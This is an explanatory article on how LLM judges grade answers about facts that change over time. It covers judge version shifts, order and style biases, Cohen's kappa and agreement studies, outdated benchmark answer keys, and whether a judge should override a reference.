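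For outdated knowledge, the surveys suggested retraining the judge or giving it access to a current source. Most evaluators can't retrain a commercial model, so they wait for the next version and switch to it. The newer model's training data may include the engineer's move, but the model may also grade more harshly or more leniently than the old one.

Sunkavalli had twelve judges score the same 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran similar comparisons on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals and reported the changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread.

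| Old and new judge | What they scored | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Essays | 45 points higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | 133 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | 19 points lower |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Essays | 125 points higher |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | 71 points lower |
| Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.6 27B | Proposals | 0.33 SD higher |
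| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Proposals | 0.73 SD lower |

New versions are evidently not always stricter. Zhang and Yang also found that after an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. An average would hide this failure. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, but it no longer gave different scores based on them.

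One experiment tested whether the versions disagreed because one had more knowledge. Giving both versions the same packet of facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap, and irrelevant packets had about as much effect. The packets covered only around 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had confirmed, so this was a weak test of what better evidence could do. Still, the results suggest that changing the version can move scores for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

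Evaluators can correct for this by having both versions score the same set of items, preferably ones with human scores. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls to the judges to identify the kind of change. If only the average has moved, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the ranking of the items has changed, the evaluator needs to score them again, and if the scores have bunched together, the evaluator shouldn't use the new judge.

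When facts change over time, the fixed set should cover both facts that never change and facts that changed after the old judge's cutoff. Suppose a new judge raises the average score of current answers from 6.0 to 6.5 on the unchanging facts and from 4.0 to 6.2 on the changed ones. The rise on the unchanging facts suggests that the scale moved by 0.5. Subtracting that from the 2.2-point rise on the changed facts leaves 1.7 points that probably come from newer knowledge. Without the unchanging facts, an evaluator would credit all 2.2 points to knowledge.

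This subtraction assumes that the scale moved equally for both groups, which may not be true. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, the new version scored weak proposals 0.80 SD lower and strong ones 0.43 SD higher. Comparing answers that the old judge scored similarly would make the assumption safer. An evaluator who turns scores into pass-or-fail verdicts would also have to remeasure the judge's sensitivity and specificity after every replacement.

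### Order and style when the judge lacks the fact

No published study seems to have measured any of these effects separately for changed and unchanged facts. Zarei and colleagues came closest, because they used articles newer than the judges' training data. But the judges were given each article, so the study didn't test how they judge when their knowledge is outdated or missing.

A judge that doesn't know the relevant fact may rely more on order and style. The earlier table shows how this could happen even if the bias toward the first answer stayed constant, with a flip rate of 13% for a judge with a firm belief and 61% for one with none. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when it scored two responses within a point of each other, but were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shi and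 colleagues that also links position bias to the difference in quality between the answers.

Zarei and colleagues describe position as a fallback for judges that can't easily tell which answer is better, but the pairs on which their judges flipped were barely more similar in wording than the rest (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 is identical). *Tampered ML* found order effects even where a model could identify a decisive flaw. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that could declare a tie did so every time two plain answers were identical. Their order effects appeared when one answer displayed citations and the other didn't. Judges may therefore be less prone to order effects when two answers are identical than when they differ visibly in a way the judge can't evaluate, as "She works at A" and "She works at B" do.

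A judge could prefer an outdated answer because of its style. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) studied pairs of answers to maths problems in which exactly one was correct. Judges chose the correct answer more often when it came from the stronger model than when it came from the weaker one, perhaps because stronger models write more convincingly. A small system with a search tool might correctly say that the engineer works at B, while a larger one without search explains at length that she works at A. A judge that didn't know she had ever worked at either company would have to rely mostly on the writing.

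Like style, a date label can also sway a judge regardless of an answer's content. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one response in each pair as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950. Swapping the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points on a creative-writing dataset and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4, both towards the response labelled new. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same preference and reports that judges rarely mentioned the label in their explanations. A 2026 label would push a judge towards the correct answer, "She works at B", but it would also push a judge towards the incorrect answer "She works at C". An outdated answer that a system generates today also carries today's date.

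## Agreement between judges and human graders

Evaluators usually justify using a judge with an agreement study, in which the judge and one or more people grade the same sample of answers and the evaluators count how often the verdicts match. If the judge matches people about as often as people match each other, they let it grade the rest alone. When facts change over time, a high match rate can be weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because the sample may contain few facts that changed recently and the people may have used the same sources as the judge.

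### Cohen's kappa

Suppose 80 of 100 answers about people's employers are right. A judge that accepts everything will agree with a careful person on 80 of them without having checked anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and pₑ is the share that would match if each grader kept its overall acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

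| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 75 | 5 |
| **Judge rejects** | 5 | 15 |

In this example the two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers, so pₒ is 0.90. Each accepts 80%, so by chance they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, which makes pₑ 0.68. Kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69, compared with 0 for the judge that accepts everything. If each grader had accepted half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

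Kappa therefore depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare. It also does not show what the disagreements are about. The five answers that the judge wrongly rejected could all be about people who had just changed jobs, and kappa would still be 0.69.

### FreshQA and its answer key

FreshQA, introduced in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), was an early attempt to grade answers about current facts. It contains 600 questions sorted by how quickly the facts change, some with false premises (such as when the UK adopted the euro). Each question has a date for its next review, and the set excludes any whose answer was likely to change more than once a week.

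Answers were graded in two modes. Under relaxed grading, a response passes if its main answer is right, even if it includes invented or outdated details that don't affect that answer much. Under strict grading, any such detail makes the response fail. Suppose a model correctly says that the engineer works at B, but says she spent ten years at A when she spent six. The response passes under relaxed grading and fails under strict grading. A response that names B but adds that she still works at A fails in both modes, because the addition contradicts the main answer.

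Strict grading also fails some hedged answers that pass under relaxed grading. One model answered that the United Nations had 193 members "as of" its 2021 cutoff. This passed only under relaxed grading, because a reader couldn't tell whether the number was still current. An answer with a similar hedge about the first footballer to score 100 international goals passed under both, because that fact can't change.

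Vu and colleagues made more than 50,000 judgments by hand. They also built an automatic judge called FreshEval. It receives the question, a list of valid answers, the response and some graded examples, and writes a comment before its verdict. They compared FreshEval with two human graders on 100 answers.

| Graders compared | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 99% | 96% |
| FreshEval and the first person | 97% | 97% |
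| FreshEval and the second person | 96% | 95% |

On average, FreshEval agreed with human graders 96.5% of the time under relaxed grading and 96% under strict grading. Under strict grading, all the disagreements were on questions with false premises, which made up half of the sample. These rates aren't corrected for chance agreement, but kappa, which is, would probably be high too. If the human graders and the judge had each accepted 20 of the 100 answers, 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.875.

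In a footnote, Vu and colleagues report that giving FreshEval search results didn't improve its agreement with human graders. This is unsurprising, since the list of valid answers already contained what a search would have found. The study therefore measured how well a judge applies a current answer key, and couldn't show whether the judge had any current information of its own. If an entry in the key had been out of date, the human graders and the judge would probably have made the same mistake.

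Someone therefore has to keep the answer key up to date. The FreshLLMs maintainers promise updates every week or on request, and their repository lists a dated version for nearly every week from late February to late October 2024. They recommend using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 rather than a January 2024 version as the judge, because the older one agreed slightly better with people in a small test. They still consider human graders more reliable.

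NVIDIA's newer documentation still lists its *FreshQA Evaluator*, which applies the relaxed rules to research agents. GPT-4o is the default judge, and each question can have up to ten acceptable answers. The agents search the live web, but the judge compares their answers with a stored file. Some of the sample answers are labelled "as of dataset creation", including 192 for Geoff Hinton's h-index, a citation-based measure. An agent that found today's figure would fail if the figure had changed and nobody had edited the file. Another sample answer gives the age of the richest person in the world as 54, Elon Musk's age when the dataset was made. He turned 55 in June 2026, so that answer is out of date even if he is still the richest.

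The default judge may add its own errors, since GPT-4o sometimes rejected answers that matched the reference in the swapped-reference test, even when the new value was plausible. Its agreement with human graders is therefore worth rechecking on questions whose answers in the key have recently changed.

### Looking people up

*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) uses 119 queries in four languages to compare four products that find people for recruiters, sales teams and others. Most of the queries have no answer key. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, looks up each person on the live web.

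One sample query asks for senior ML engineers at Google in the Bay Area. A language model first splits it into three criteria: the person is a senior ML engineer or equivalent, currently works at Google, and lives in the San Francisco Bay Area. (When the researchers repeated this step five times on 30 queries, 94.7% of the criteria kept the same meaning.) The judge then searches for evidence on each criterion and grades it as met (1), partially met (0.5) or not met (0). The person's relevance is the mean of these grades:

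relevance = sum of the criterion grades / number of criteria

Suppose a product returns an engineer who has left Google for another company nearby.

| Criterion | If the search finds her new job | If the search finds only her old profile |
|---|---|---|
| Senior ML engineer or equivalent | 1 | 1 |
| Currently employed at Google | 0 | 1 |
| Located in the Bay Area | 1 | 1 |
| **Relevance** | **0.67** | **1.00** |

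The benchmark counts anyone with a relevance of at least 0.5 as "qualified", so a candidate who has left the company the recruiter asked about can still qualify. If the query has only two criteria, she qualifies by meeting the other one. A judge could therefore miss her move without changing the qualified label, and an agreement study based on that label wouldn't count the mistake.

To check the judge, two trained annotators graded 200 person-query pairs without knowing which product had returned each person. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the annotators' consensus.

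| What the graders decided | Agreement | Reported kappa, judge and people | Reported kappa, the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, partially met or not met | 86.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Qualified or not | 93.0% | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The judge's relevance grades also had a correlation of 0.89 with the human graders'. Three other judge models ranked the products in the same order. Their agreement with the Gemini judge, not with people, was a kappa of 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini.

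The whole evaluation cost $150.04. Running the four products cost $47.80 and judging cost about $102. Most of the judging cost was for web searches, because each criterion needs its own search. A judge that searched only when unsure would cost less. The evaluation was cheap compared with paying people to check several thousand search results.

#### Kappas that are too high

The two kappas for the judge can't both be ordinary kappas, and the one for the qualified label can't be right at all. With two possible verdicts, kappa is highest when chance agreement is lowest, which happens when the graders each accept about half of the items. Chance agreement is then about 0.5, and 93.0% agreement gives

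κ = (0.93 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.86

Chance agreement can be slightly lower if all the disagreements are in the same direction. Allowing for that, the highest kappa possible with an agreement rate of p is

p² / (1 + (1 − p)²)

which is 0.861 here. A kappa of 0.88 would need agreement on at least 188 of the 200 pairs, and 93.0% is only 186.

*PeopleSearchBench* reports 86.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.84. With three grades, however, chance agreement can't fall much below a third, so 86.5% agreement allows a kappa of about 0.80 at most. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one grader chooses "met" and the other "partially met", could be higher, but the paper doesn't mention weighting, and weighting makes no difference with only two categories. The paper also breaks down 26 disagreements, although 86.5% agreement on 200 cases would leave 27.

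These discrepancies are small, and a kappa of 0.86 would still be good. But they suggest that the figures need recalculating from the original verdicts before anyone relies on the second decimal place.

#### What the agreement leaves open

*PeopleSearchBench* contrasts its method with judges that rely on parametric knowledge, but it reports no such judge as a baseline, so its agreement figures don't show how much search contributed. Running Gemini without search on the same 200 pairs would have shown this. Search probably helped a lot, since few models would know where an ordinary engineer works.

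The grade "not met" can mean either that the evidence contradicts a criterion or that the search found nothing about it. If the criterion is working at Google, an engineer who works there but has almost no online presence could get the same grade as one who left last year. The researchers acknowledge that their method may undervalue people with little public information. "Partially met" has a similar problem. When a search for Anthropic's co-founders returned conflicting information about some of them, the judge graded the disputed claims as partially met. An engineer with an old page at company A and a new one at company B might get half credit for working at each, although she works only at B.

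The stated test dates, January 15 to 22, 2025, must be wrong. One of the four products ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4 has a declared knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so the newer model can't have been available that month. The revised paper cites work from June 2026 but still gives the January 2025 dates. The error matters more here than in most benchmarks, because whether someone "currently" works at Google depends on the test date.

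The team behind Lessie co-wrote the paper, and Lessie came first with 65.2 out of 100, ahead of Exa at 55.0, Claude Code at 46.0 and Juicebox at 45.8. Neither the judge nor the annotators knew which product had returned each person, so favouritism in individual verdicts is unlikely. The choice of queries and measures could still favour Lessie. For example, one third of the score is for how complete and usable each profile is, although Lessie also leads without that part.

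Other people-search tests obtain their facts differently. In Exa's (2025) benchmark of 1,400 queries, a judge reads the page that a search returned and checks it against the query. If the engineer hasn't updated her profile since leaving A, the judge would pass her as a current employee of A. For *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), professional headhunters wrote reference answers, and a judge scores responses against them from 1 to 5. One sample task lists a developer's job as running from August 2023 to the present, which will be true only until he leaves.

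### Amended laws

Legal questions have an advantage over questions about employers, because an official date usually settles which rule applied. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions about German statutes with the help of a language model, and had legal experts check every question and answer. In one question, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The law required a signed letter through 2024, but an email has been enough since January 1, 2025. A model that has learned only the old rule would wrongly say the objection is invalid.

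The researchers also wrote questions for which the older rule is correct. In one, a police officer in 2017 orders a blood sample from a driver without asking a judge, some months before a new law allowed this. A model that applies today's law gets the answer wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the answers from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the outcome, the reasoning, the legal basis and whether the answer applied the right version of the law. It received the expert-checked answer with each question, so it could grade an answer about the email rule even if its training data did not include the change to that rule. A legal expert then scored 192 of the answers, from 48 questions, on the same criteria.

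| Group of answers | Kappa, judge and expert |
|---|---|
| All 192 answers | 0.751 |
| Questions on amendments after the cutoff | 0.821 |
| Questions on the law before an amendment | 0.696 |
| Scores for the outcome | 0.860 |
| Scores for the legal basis | 0.549 |
| Answers from models given the statutes in force on the relevant date | 0.733 to 0.805 |
| Answers from memory or web search | 0.593 to 0.639 |

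The 0.821 suggests that a judge with a current reference can grade answers about recent changes. However, Prior and colleagues chose the cutoff of November 1, 2024 for the models they tested. The judge is a newer model and may have learned some of the amendments in training, so its knowledge may not have conflicted with the reference.

The lower figure, 0.696, could mean that the judge sometimes applied the current law when the reference relied on the old one. That would fit the swapped-reference results, in which judges did worse when the reference contradicted their stored knowledge. But the difference between the two kappas could also be due to chance. If the sample was split evenly among the three question types, each kappa is based on only 16 questions, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They also don't explain how they sorted continuous scores into the categories that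 kappa requires.

The judge and the expert agreed least on answers that models gave from memory or with web search, the settings in which models most often applied the wrong version of the law. This may be because outdated answers are harder to grade. But kappa also tends to be lower when most answers in a group are wrong, even if the number of disagreements is the same, so the table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

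Agreement was highest on the outcome, but the outcome is also the easiest part for an outdated model to get right by luck, since many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 earned a perfect outcome score on 40% of the questions about recent amendments and a perfect reasoning score on none. Similarly, in the engineer example, if A and B are both in London, a model with outdated information that places her at A will correctly say that she works in London. A judge and a human grader who both check only the outcome will agree that the answer is correct, and neither will detect the outdated information.

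### Facts about a user

A chat assistant that remembers its user often needs facts that no judge could have learned in training. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests such assistants with 500 questions about invented users, each with a long history of conversations. In some questions, a detail of the user's life changes in a later conversation, and the assistant has to give the latest version.

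The judge, GPT-4o, receives the question, the correct answer and the response, but not the conversations. Its instructions for changed facts are to accept a response that includes old information as long as the updated answer is the required one. So "She used to work at A and now works at B" passes. The instructions are less clear on whether to accept a response that lists both companies without indicating which is current.

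Wu and colleagues had experts check the judge on 30 responses of this kind from each of two models, and the judge was right on all 60. Across all question types it was right 98% of the time for one model and 97% for the other. In the swapped-reference test, GPT-4o had learned facts that contradicted the references. Here, it had no belief about the user to put ahead of the reference, so the contrast supports the idea that memory causes those failures. (Later judges may have seen the published dataset in training, but GPT-4o's version was older than the dataset.)

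A judge that grades all 30 responses correctly may still make mistakes on others. A judge that was wrong 9.5% of the time would get 30 in a row right about once in 20 tries.

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, examined how stable these verdicts are. Chanhnourack develops a memory product and used it to answer all 500 questions. When GPT-4o graded one set of answers a second time, three verdicts changed. Rewording the instructions for updated facts changed one of 72 verdicts, and three repetitions gave the same result.

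Small disagreements can still determine a ranking. In the same audit, two versions of the system wrote their answers with different language models, Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Judge | Opus, answers accepted | Sol, answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 479 of 500 | 474 of 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 469 of 500 | 471 of 500 |

The judges gave the same verdict on 97.6% of the Opus answers and 98.6% of the Sol answers, but they ranked the two systems in opposite order. The reversal came from 30 questions where the right response was to say that the information was missing. Neither judge found a large enough lead to establish which system is better, so the sensible conclusion is that the systems are about equal.

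#### Penalising the old value

*HEAMS* (2026) still uses the lenient instruction from LongMemEval, but *MoM* (2026) treats outdated answers separately. On the 78 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, it counts how many wrong answers match the old value, which distinguishes missed updates from made-up answers. The count excludes responses that pass but also repeat the old value.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, go further and subtract points for the old value. Their benchmark, Memora, has longer histories in which the same detail may change many times. Each question comes with criteria for what a response must include and criteria for what it must leave out. The score is

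score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where P is the share of inclusion criteria that the response meets, F is the share of exclusion criteria that it meets, and λ is the share of all the criteria that are exclusions. Suppose there is one criterion of each kind, and a response says that the engineer works at both A and B. Then P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 0.5, so the response scores 0.5. LongMemEval's instruction might have given it full marks.

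Three judges vote on each criterion, and their combined vote matched human annotations 88.3% of the time on average. Uddin and colleagues report kappas of 0.86 to 0.90 between the annotators but only a raw rate for the judges, so the figures can't be compared directly. Since each decision is a yes or no, the formula above puts the judges' kappa at about 0.77 or less. The annotators therefore agreed with the judges noticeably less than with each other.

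In the hardest cases, nobody states that the old fact has stopped being true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions breaking a leg. An assistant should realise that cycling advice no longer fits. There are many good ways to respond, so the judge grades against a description of the user's situation instead of a model answer. The judge agreed with people 95.8% of the time, while the best model tested answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Even in these cases, the judge doesn't have to work out what has changed, because that is already in the description.

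### Agreement on the facts that changed

None of these studies reports agreement separately for facts that changed after the judge's cutoff, and an overall figure can hide complete failure on those facts. In the earlier example with 5% of items changed, Fresh is right on 90% of all items, Stale gives the old value on 90% of all items, and the judge marks every old value as correct.

| | Fresh | Stale |
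|---|---|---|
| True score | 90% | 85.5% |
| Judge's score | 85.5% | 90% |
| Judge's verdicts that are right, all items | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Judge's verdicts that are right, changed items | 10% | 10% |

This judge would agree with accurate human graders on 95.5% of answers, about the same rate as FreshEval. With equal numbers of answers from the two systems, its kappa would be 0.79, higher than the overall figure in the statutory study. Yet it ranks the worse system first. In a random sample of 200 answers, about ten would involve changed facts, and the judge would be wrong on nine of those. Someone who looked only at the total would see nine disagreements in 200 and probably find that acceptable.

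An evaluator can avoid this by deliberately choosing facts that have changed and including both current and outdated answers about each. The sample has to be large enough, since even 30 correct verdicts in a row don't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. The judge's agreement on these answers also has to be reported separately, because averaging it with the rest would hide it again.

High agreement with human graders shows that a judge is accurate only if the human verdicts are right. In *PeopleSearchBench*, the judge had found evidence that the annotators had missed in eight of the 26 disagreements that the researchers examined. Because the annotators used the same search tools as the judge, they could also make the same mistakes. For example, if the top search result is an old staff page that lists an engineer at her former employer, the judge and the annotators may all conclude that she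 still works there. If this happened for 10% of the people in a sample and everyone graded the rest correctly, agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 1 despite the errors. To find those errors, at least some of the human graders would need a source that the search doesn't cover, such as the employer's own records or the engineer herself.

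## Audits of answer keys that have gone out of date

The answer key of SelfAware, a question set from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, but the correct answer is now India. A judge that follows this outdated key as instructed will mark "India" wrong and "China" right, even if it learned in training that India had overtaken China.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers had gone out of date in five popular factuality benchmarks. Unlike FreshQA, these benchmarks have no maintainers who regularly revise the answer keys.

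### Three measures of an outdated key

Jiang and colleagues first had a language model pick out the questions about time-varying facts. A search pipeline then looked up the current answer to each one in July 2025, and eight models answered the same questions. An LLM judge compared the key, the retrieved answer and the model's answer. All three measures use only the questions about time-varying facts:

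drift score = questions whose key differs from the current answer / all these questions

misleading rate = questions where the model's answer is current but differs from the key / all these questions

gap = share of the model's answers that match the current answer − share that match the key

The population question adds one to the count of outdated keys whatever a model answers. The other two measures depend on the answer.

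| Model's answer | Matches the current answer | Matches the key | Adds to misleading rate | Adds to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No | Yes | +1 |
| China | No | Yes | No | −1 |
| United States | No | No | No | 0 |

The gap can be close to zero even when many grades are wrong, because undeserved passes cancel undeserved failures. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.1 points, yet the key marked 11.4% of its answers wrong even though they were current. Subtracting the gap from this rate shows that the key also passed 11.3% that were not current, so nearly a quarter of the grades were wrong.

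### Results by benchmark

The last two columns of this table are for GPT-4o-mini, which gave the most current answers of the eight models on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Year | Questions about time-varying facts | Outdated keys among these | Outdated keys among all questions | Misleading rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 19.9% | +7.6 |
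| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 17.1% | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 24.1% | +13.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 23.1% | +15.6 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 22.1% | +14.9 |

The figures for all questions come from a peer reviewer of the paper, who objected that outdated keys affect only a small part of most benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the bias, which arises only on questions about changing facts. The problem matters in all five benchmarks for anyone measuring how well a model handles changing facts. For total scores, it can mostly be ignored in TriviaQA, and even on TruthfulQA the outdated key lowers GPT-4o-mini's total by only about 3 points.

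The effect also differs between models, which can change a ranking. On BoolQ's changing questions, Llama-3.1-8B matched the key 70.0% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 59.1%. Llama matched the retrieved answers 57.6% of the time and Qwen 63.8%. This is the same reversal as in the example of Fresh and Stale, except that here the outdated answers are in the key. In 28 of the 40 comparisons across all models and benchmarks, the model agreed more with the retrieved answers than with the key. The other 12 all involved Llama models.

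The passages that BoolQ supplies with its questions are also out of date. When given these passages, all eight models agreed more with the key than with the current answers. GPT-4o-mini's gap (agreement with the current answers minus agreement with the key) fell from +4.4 without the passages to −14.9 with them. If only the key were updated, the models would still be given outdated evidence.

Two of the drift scores don't fit the other results. On Natural Questions, 24.1% of GPT-4o-mini's answers matched only the current answer and 11.0% matched only the key. The key and the current answer must differ in all these cases, so at least 35% of the keys should be outdated, but the paper reports 24.2%. On BoolQ, 60.7% of the model's answers matched both, so at most 39% of the keys can be outdated, but the paper reports 63.8%. Mistakes by the LLM judge might explain part of the first discrepancy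 but hardly the second. Both drift scores match, to two decimal places, the share of current answers that the paper reports for Qwen2.5-14B on the same benchmark, so a copying error seems likely. If so, BoolQ is not unusually outdated, and roughly a third of the keys for changing facts are outdated in every benchmark.

### Language models as auditors

The audit relies on language models at each step, so it can make some of the mistakes it is meant to measure. Qwen2.5-14B selected the questions. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from Wikipedia for about 22% of them. For the rest, the pipeline ran up to 15 web searches per question until Qwen, with instructions to accept evidence that was "not the most recent", judged the evidence sufficient. An old web page could therefore supply the supposedly current answer, and if the key held the same old value, the audit would count the key as up to date.

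Both these models were also among the eight tested. GPT-4o-mini's lead in current answers may be partly due to the model having extracted some of them.

People checked a sample from each step:

- On 150 questions, Qwen's selection was 90% accurate and missed no question about a changing fact. The published scores imply that about one in six of the questions it selected in this sample didn't belong.
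- On 105 retrieved answers, the pipeline was 89.5% accurate, with only moderate agreement between annotators (a kappa of about 0.6).
- The judge's comparisons were 97% accurate, with a kappa of 0.72 between annotators.

The second check matters most. If 10.5% of the retrieved answers are wrong, and each wrong one makes a correct key look outdated, a measured drift of 37% corresponds to a true drift of about 30%. Errors that returned the old value would hide drift instead. The paper describes this check both as whether the answer reflected the evidence found and as whether it was factually correct. An answer copied from an outdated page would meet only the first standard.

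The drift score also can't distinguish a key that has become outdated from one that was always wrong. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question on whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The key is "yes", and they call it outdated because people can now watch free with adverts. But the old passage describes a paid version whose selling point was that it had no adverts. This suggests that the free version already existed, so the key was probably wrong from the start.

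Retrieving current answers for the audit's 798 questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each. Maintainers could afford to run such a search regularly and have people check only the entries where the retrieved answer differs from the key.

### When overriding the key is right

A judge that notices an outdated key could override it. The table shows when this helps, using the engineer, who now works at B.

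| Key | What the judge does | "She works at B" | "She works at A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (B) | Follows the key | Accepts, correctly | Rejects, correctly |
| Current (B) | Overrides it, believing A | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly |
| Outdated (A) | Follows the key | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly |
| Outdated (A) | Overrides it, believing B | Accepts, correctly | Rejects, correctly |

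Suppose the key is wrong on a share k of the items, the judge's belief is wrong on a share j, and the two kinds of error are independent. A judge that always overrides the key then repairs k(1 − j) of the items and spoils j(1 − k). It repairs more than it spoils only if k is larger than j, meaning the key is wrong more often than the judge. If j is 10% and the key is wrong on 3% of items, overriding repairs 2.7% of the items and spoils 9.7%. If the key is wrong on 30%, overriding repairs 27% and spoils 7%.

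Comparing the answer key's date with the judge's training cutoff gives a rough idea of which is out of date. If the key was compiled in 2019 and the judge's training data runs to 2026, the judge may have learned about changes from the seven years in between. If the key is newer than the judge's cutoff, the key should usually be trusted over the judge. But dates can't settle individual items, because a judge may still give an old value when its training data contains the new one. Errors in the key and the judge also aren't independent. If old web pages led to the same error in both, the judge won't flag it.

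An evaluator has to check the facts to know which overrides are justified. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that, without a reference written by a human expert, a judge's agreement with human annotators depended heavily on whether the judge could answer the question itself. A judge's confidence is also little help, because standard measures of uncertainty barely detected outdated beliefs.

Some evaluators therefore forbid overriding. The judge prompt in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, declares the reference correct "BY DEFINITION" and tells the judge not to second-guess it. This makes scores easier to reproduce. Two laboratories with the same key should get nearly the same results, and if someone later finds a bad entry, both can correct it and grade again. When judges override, the effective key depends on what each judge happens to believe,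 and it changes whenever an evaluator replaces the judge. (A prompt can't guarantee obedience, as *Judging Against the Reference* showed.)

The case for correctness is that people use these scores to choose systems. Someone who asks where the engineer works wants the current answer, B, but an outdated key favours the system that answers A. If a developer also trains a new model on the verdicts, that model learns to give the old answer.

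An evaluator can have the judge grade strictly by the key and record any objections in a separate field. A person can then check the objections and correct the key for everyone who uses it. This would miss some outdated entries, since judges in the RFC test often didn't report conflicts even when they had the option.

It is hard to find reliable first-hand reports of LLM judges in everyday use marking true recent facts as fabricated. The closest evidence is *RealFactBench* (2025), an experiment in which models checking real-world claims did much worse on the newest claims than on those from before 2024. Such errors may be rare in everyday use, or evaluators may miss them because a rejected true answer looks just like a mistake by the system that gave it.

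### Questions whose answers should not change

One way to keep an answer key from going out of date is to ask only questions whose answers stay fixed. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, took this approach with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Their rule was that "reference answers should not change over time", so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. They did not let writers simply add "as of 2023", because they thought this would make the questions contrived. Every question also had to be answerable as of December 31, 2023.

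Wei and colleagues used a language model to screen the questions for violations. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and said whether the answer would stay the same. They dropped a question if the two answers differed or the second person thought the answer might change.

Even so, a third person's answers to 1,000 of the questions showed that 2.8% of those questions had real faults. Most involved ambiguous wording, more than one right answer or reputable sources that disagreed. For instance, two websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The LLM judge applied the key reliably. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on only two.

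In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. While comparing sources, they removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%) and corrected some others. That share is far higher than the original estimate, but they had deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a faulty key can make a correct answer look wrong. Some errors remain. A sample entry in the paper gives the latitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, as 33.7738, which is its longitude; the city is about 14 degrees south of the equator.

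An answer key limited to questions whose answers don't change can have errors, but it doesn't gain more as time passes. However, it leaves out what many users want to know. It can include "Where did the engineer work in March 2022?" but not "Where does she work?", and a model can answer the first question perfectly without knowing that she has since changed jobs.

### Keys rebuilt from recent changes

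*LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) builds questions from recent edits to Wikidata. It compares two snapshots of the database, keeps facts that editors added or changed in between, and filters out unclear or contradictory entries. It then writes questions from the rest and runs a database query to confirm that each has exactly one answer in the newer snapshot. It also logs which snapshot each question came from, so others can trace the answer key.

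Five researchers reviewed two batches of 300 questions, one based on changes in late 2021 and the other on changes in mid-2025. Two small models, each tested with seven methods, averaged 28.8% on the older batch and 12.2% on the newer one. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.0% on the older batch and 3.3% on the newer one.

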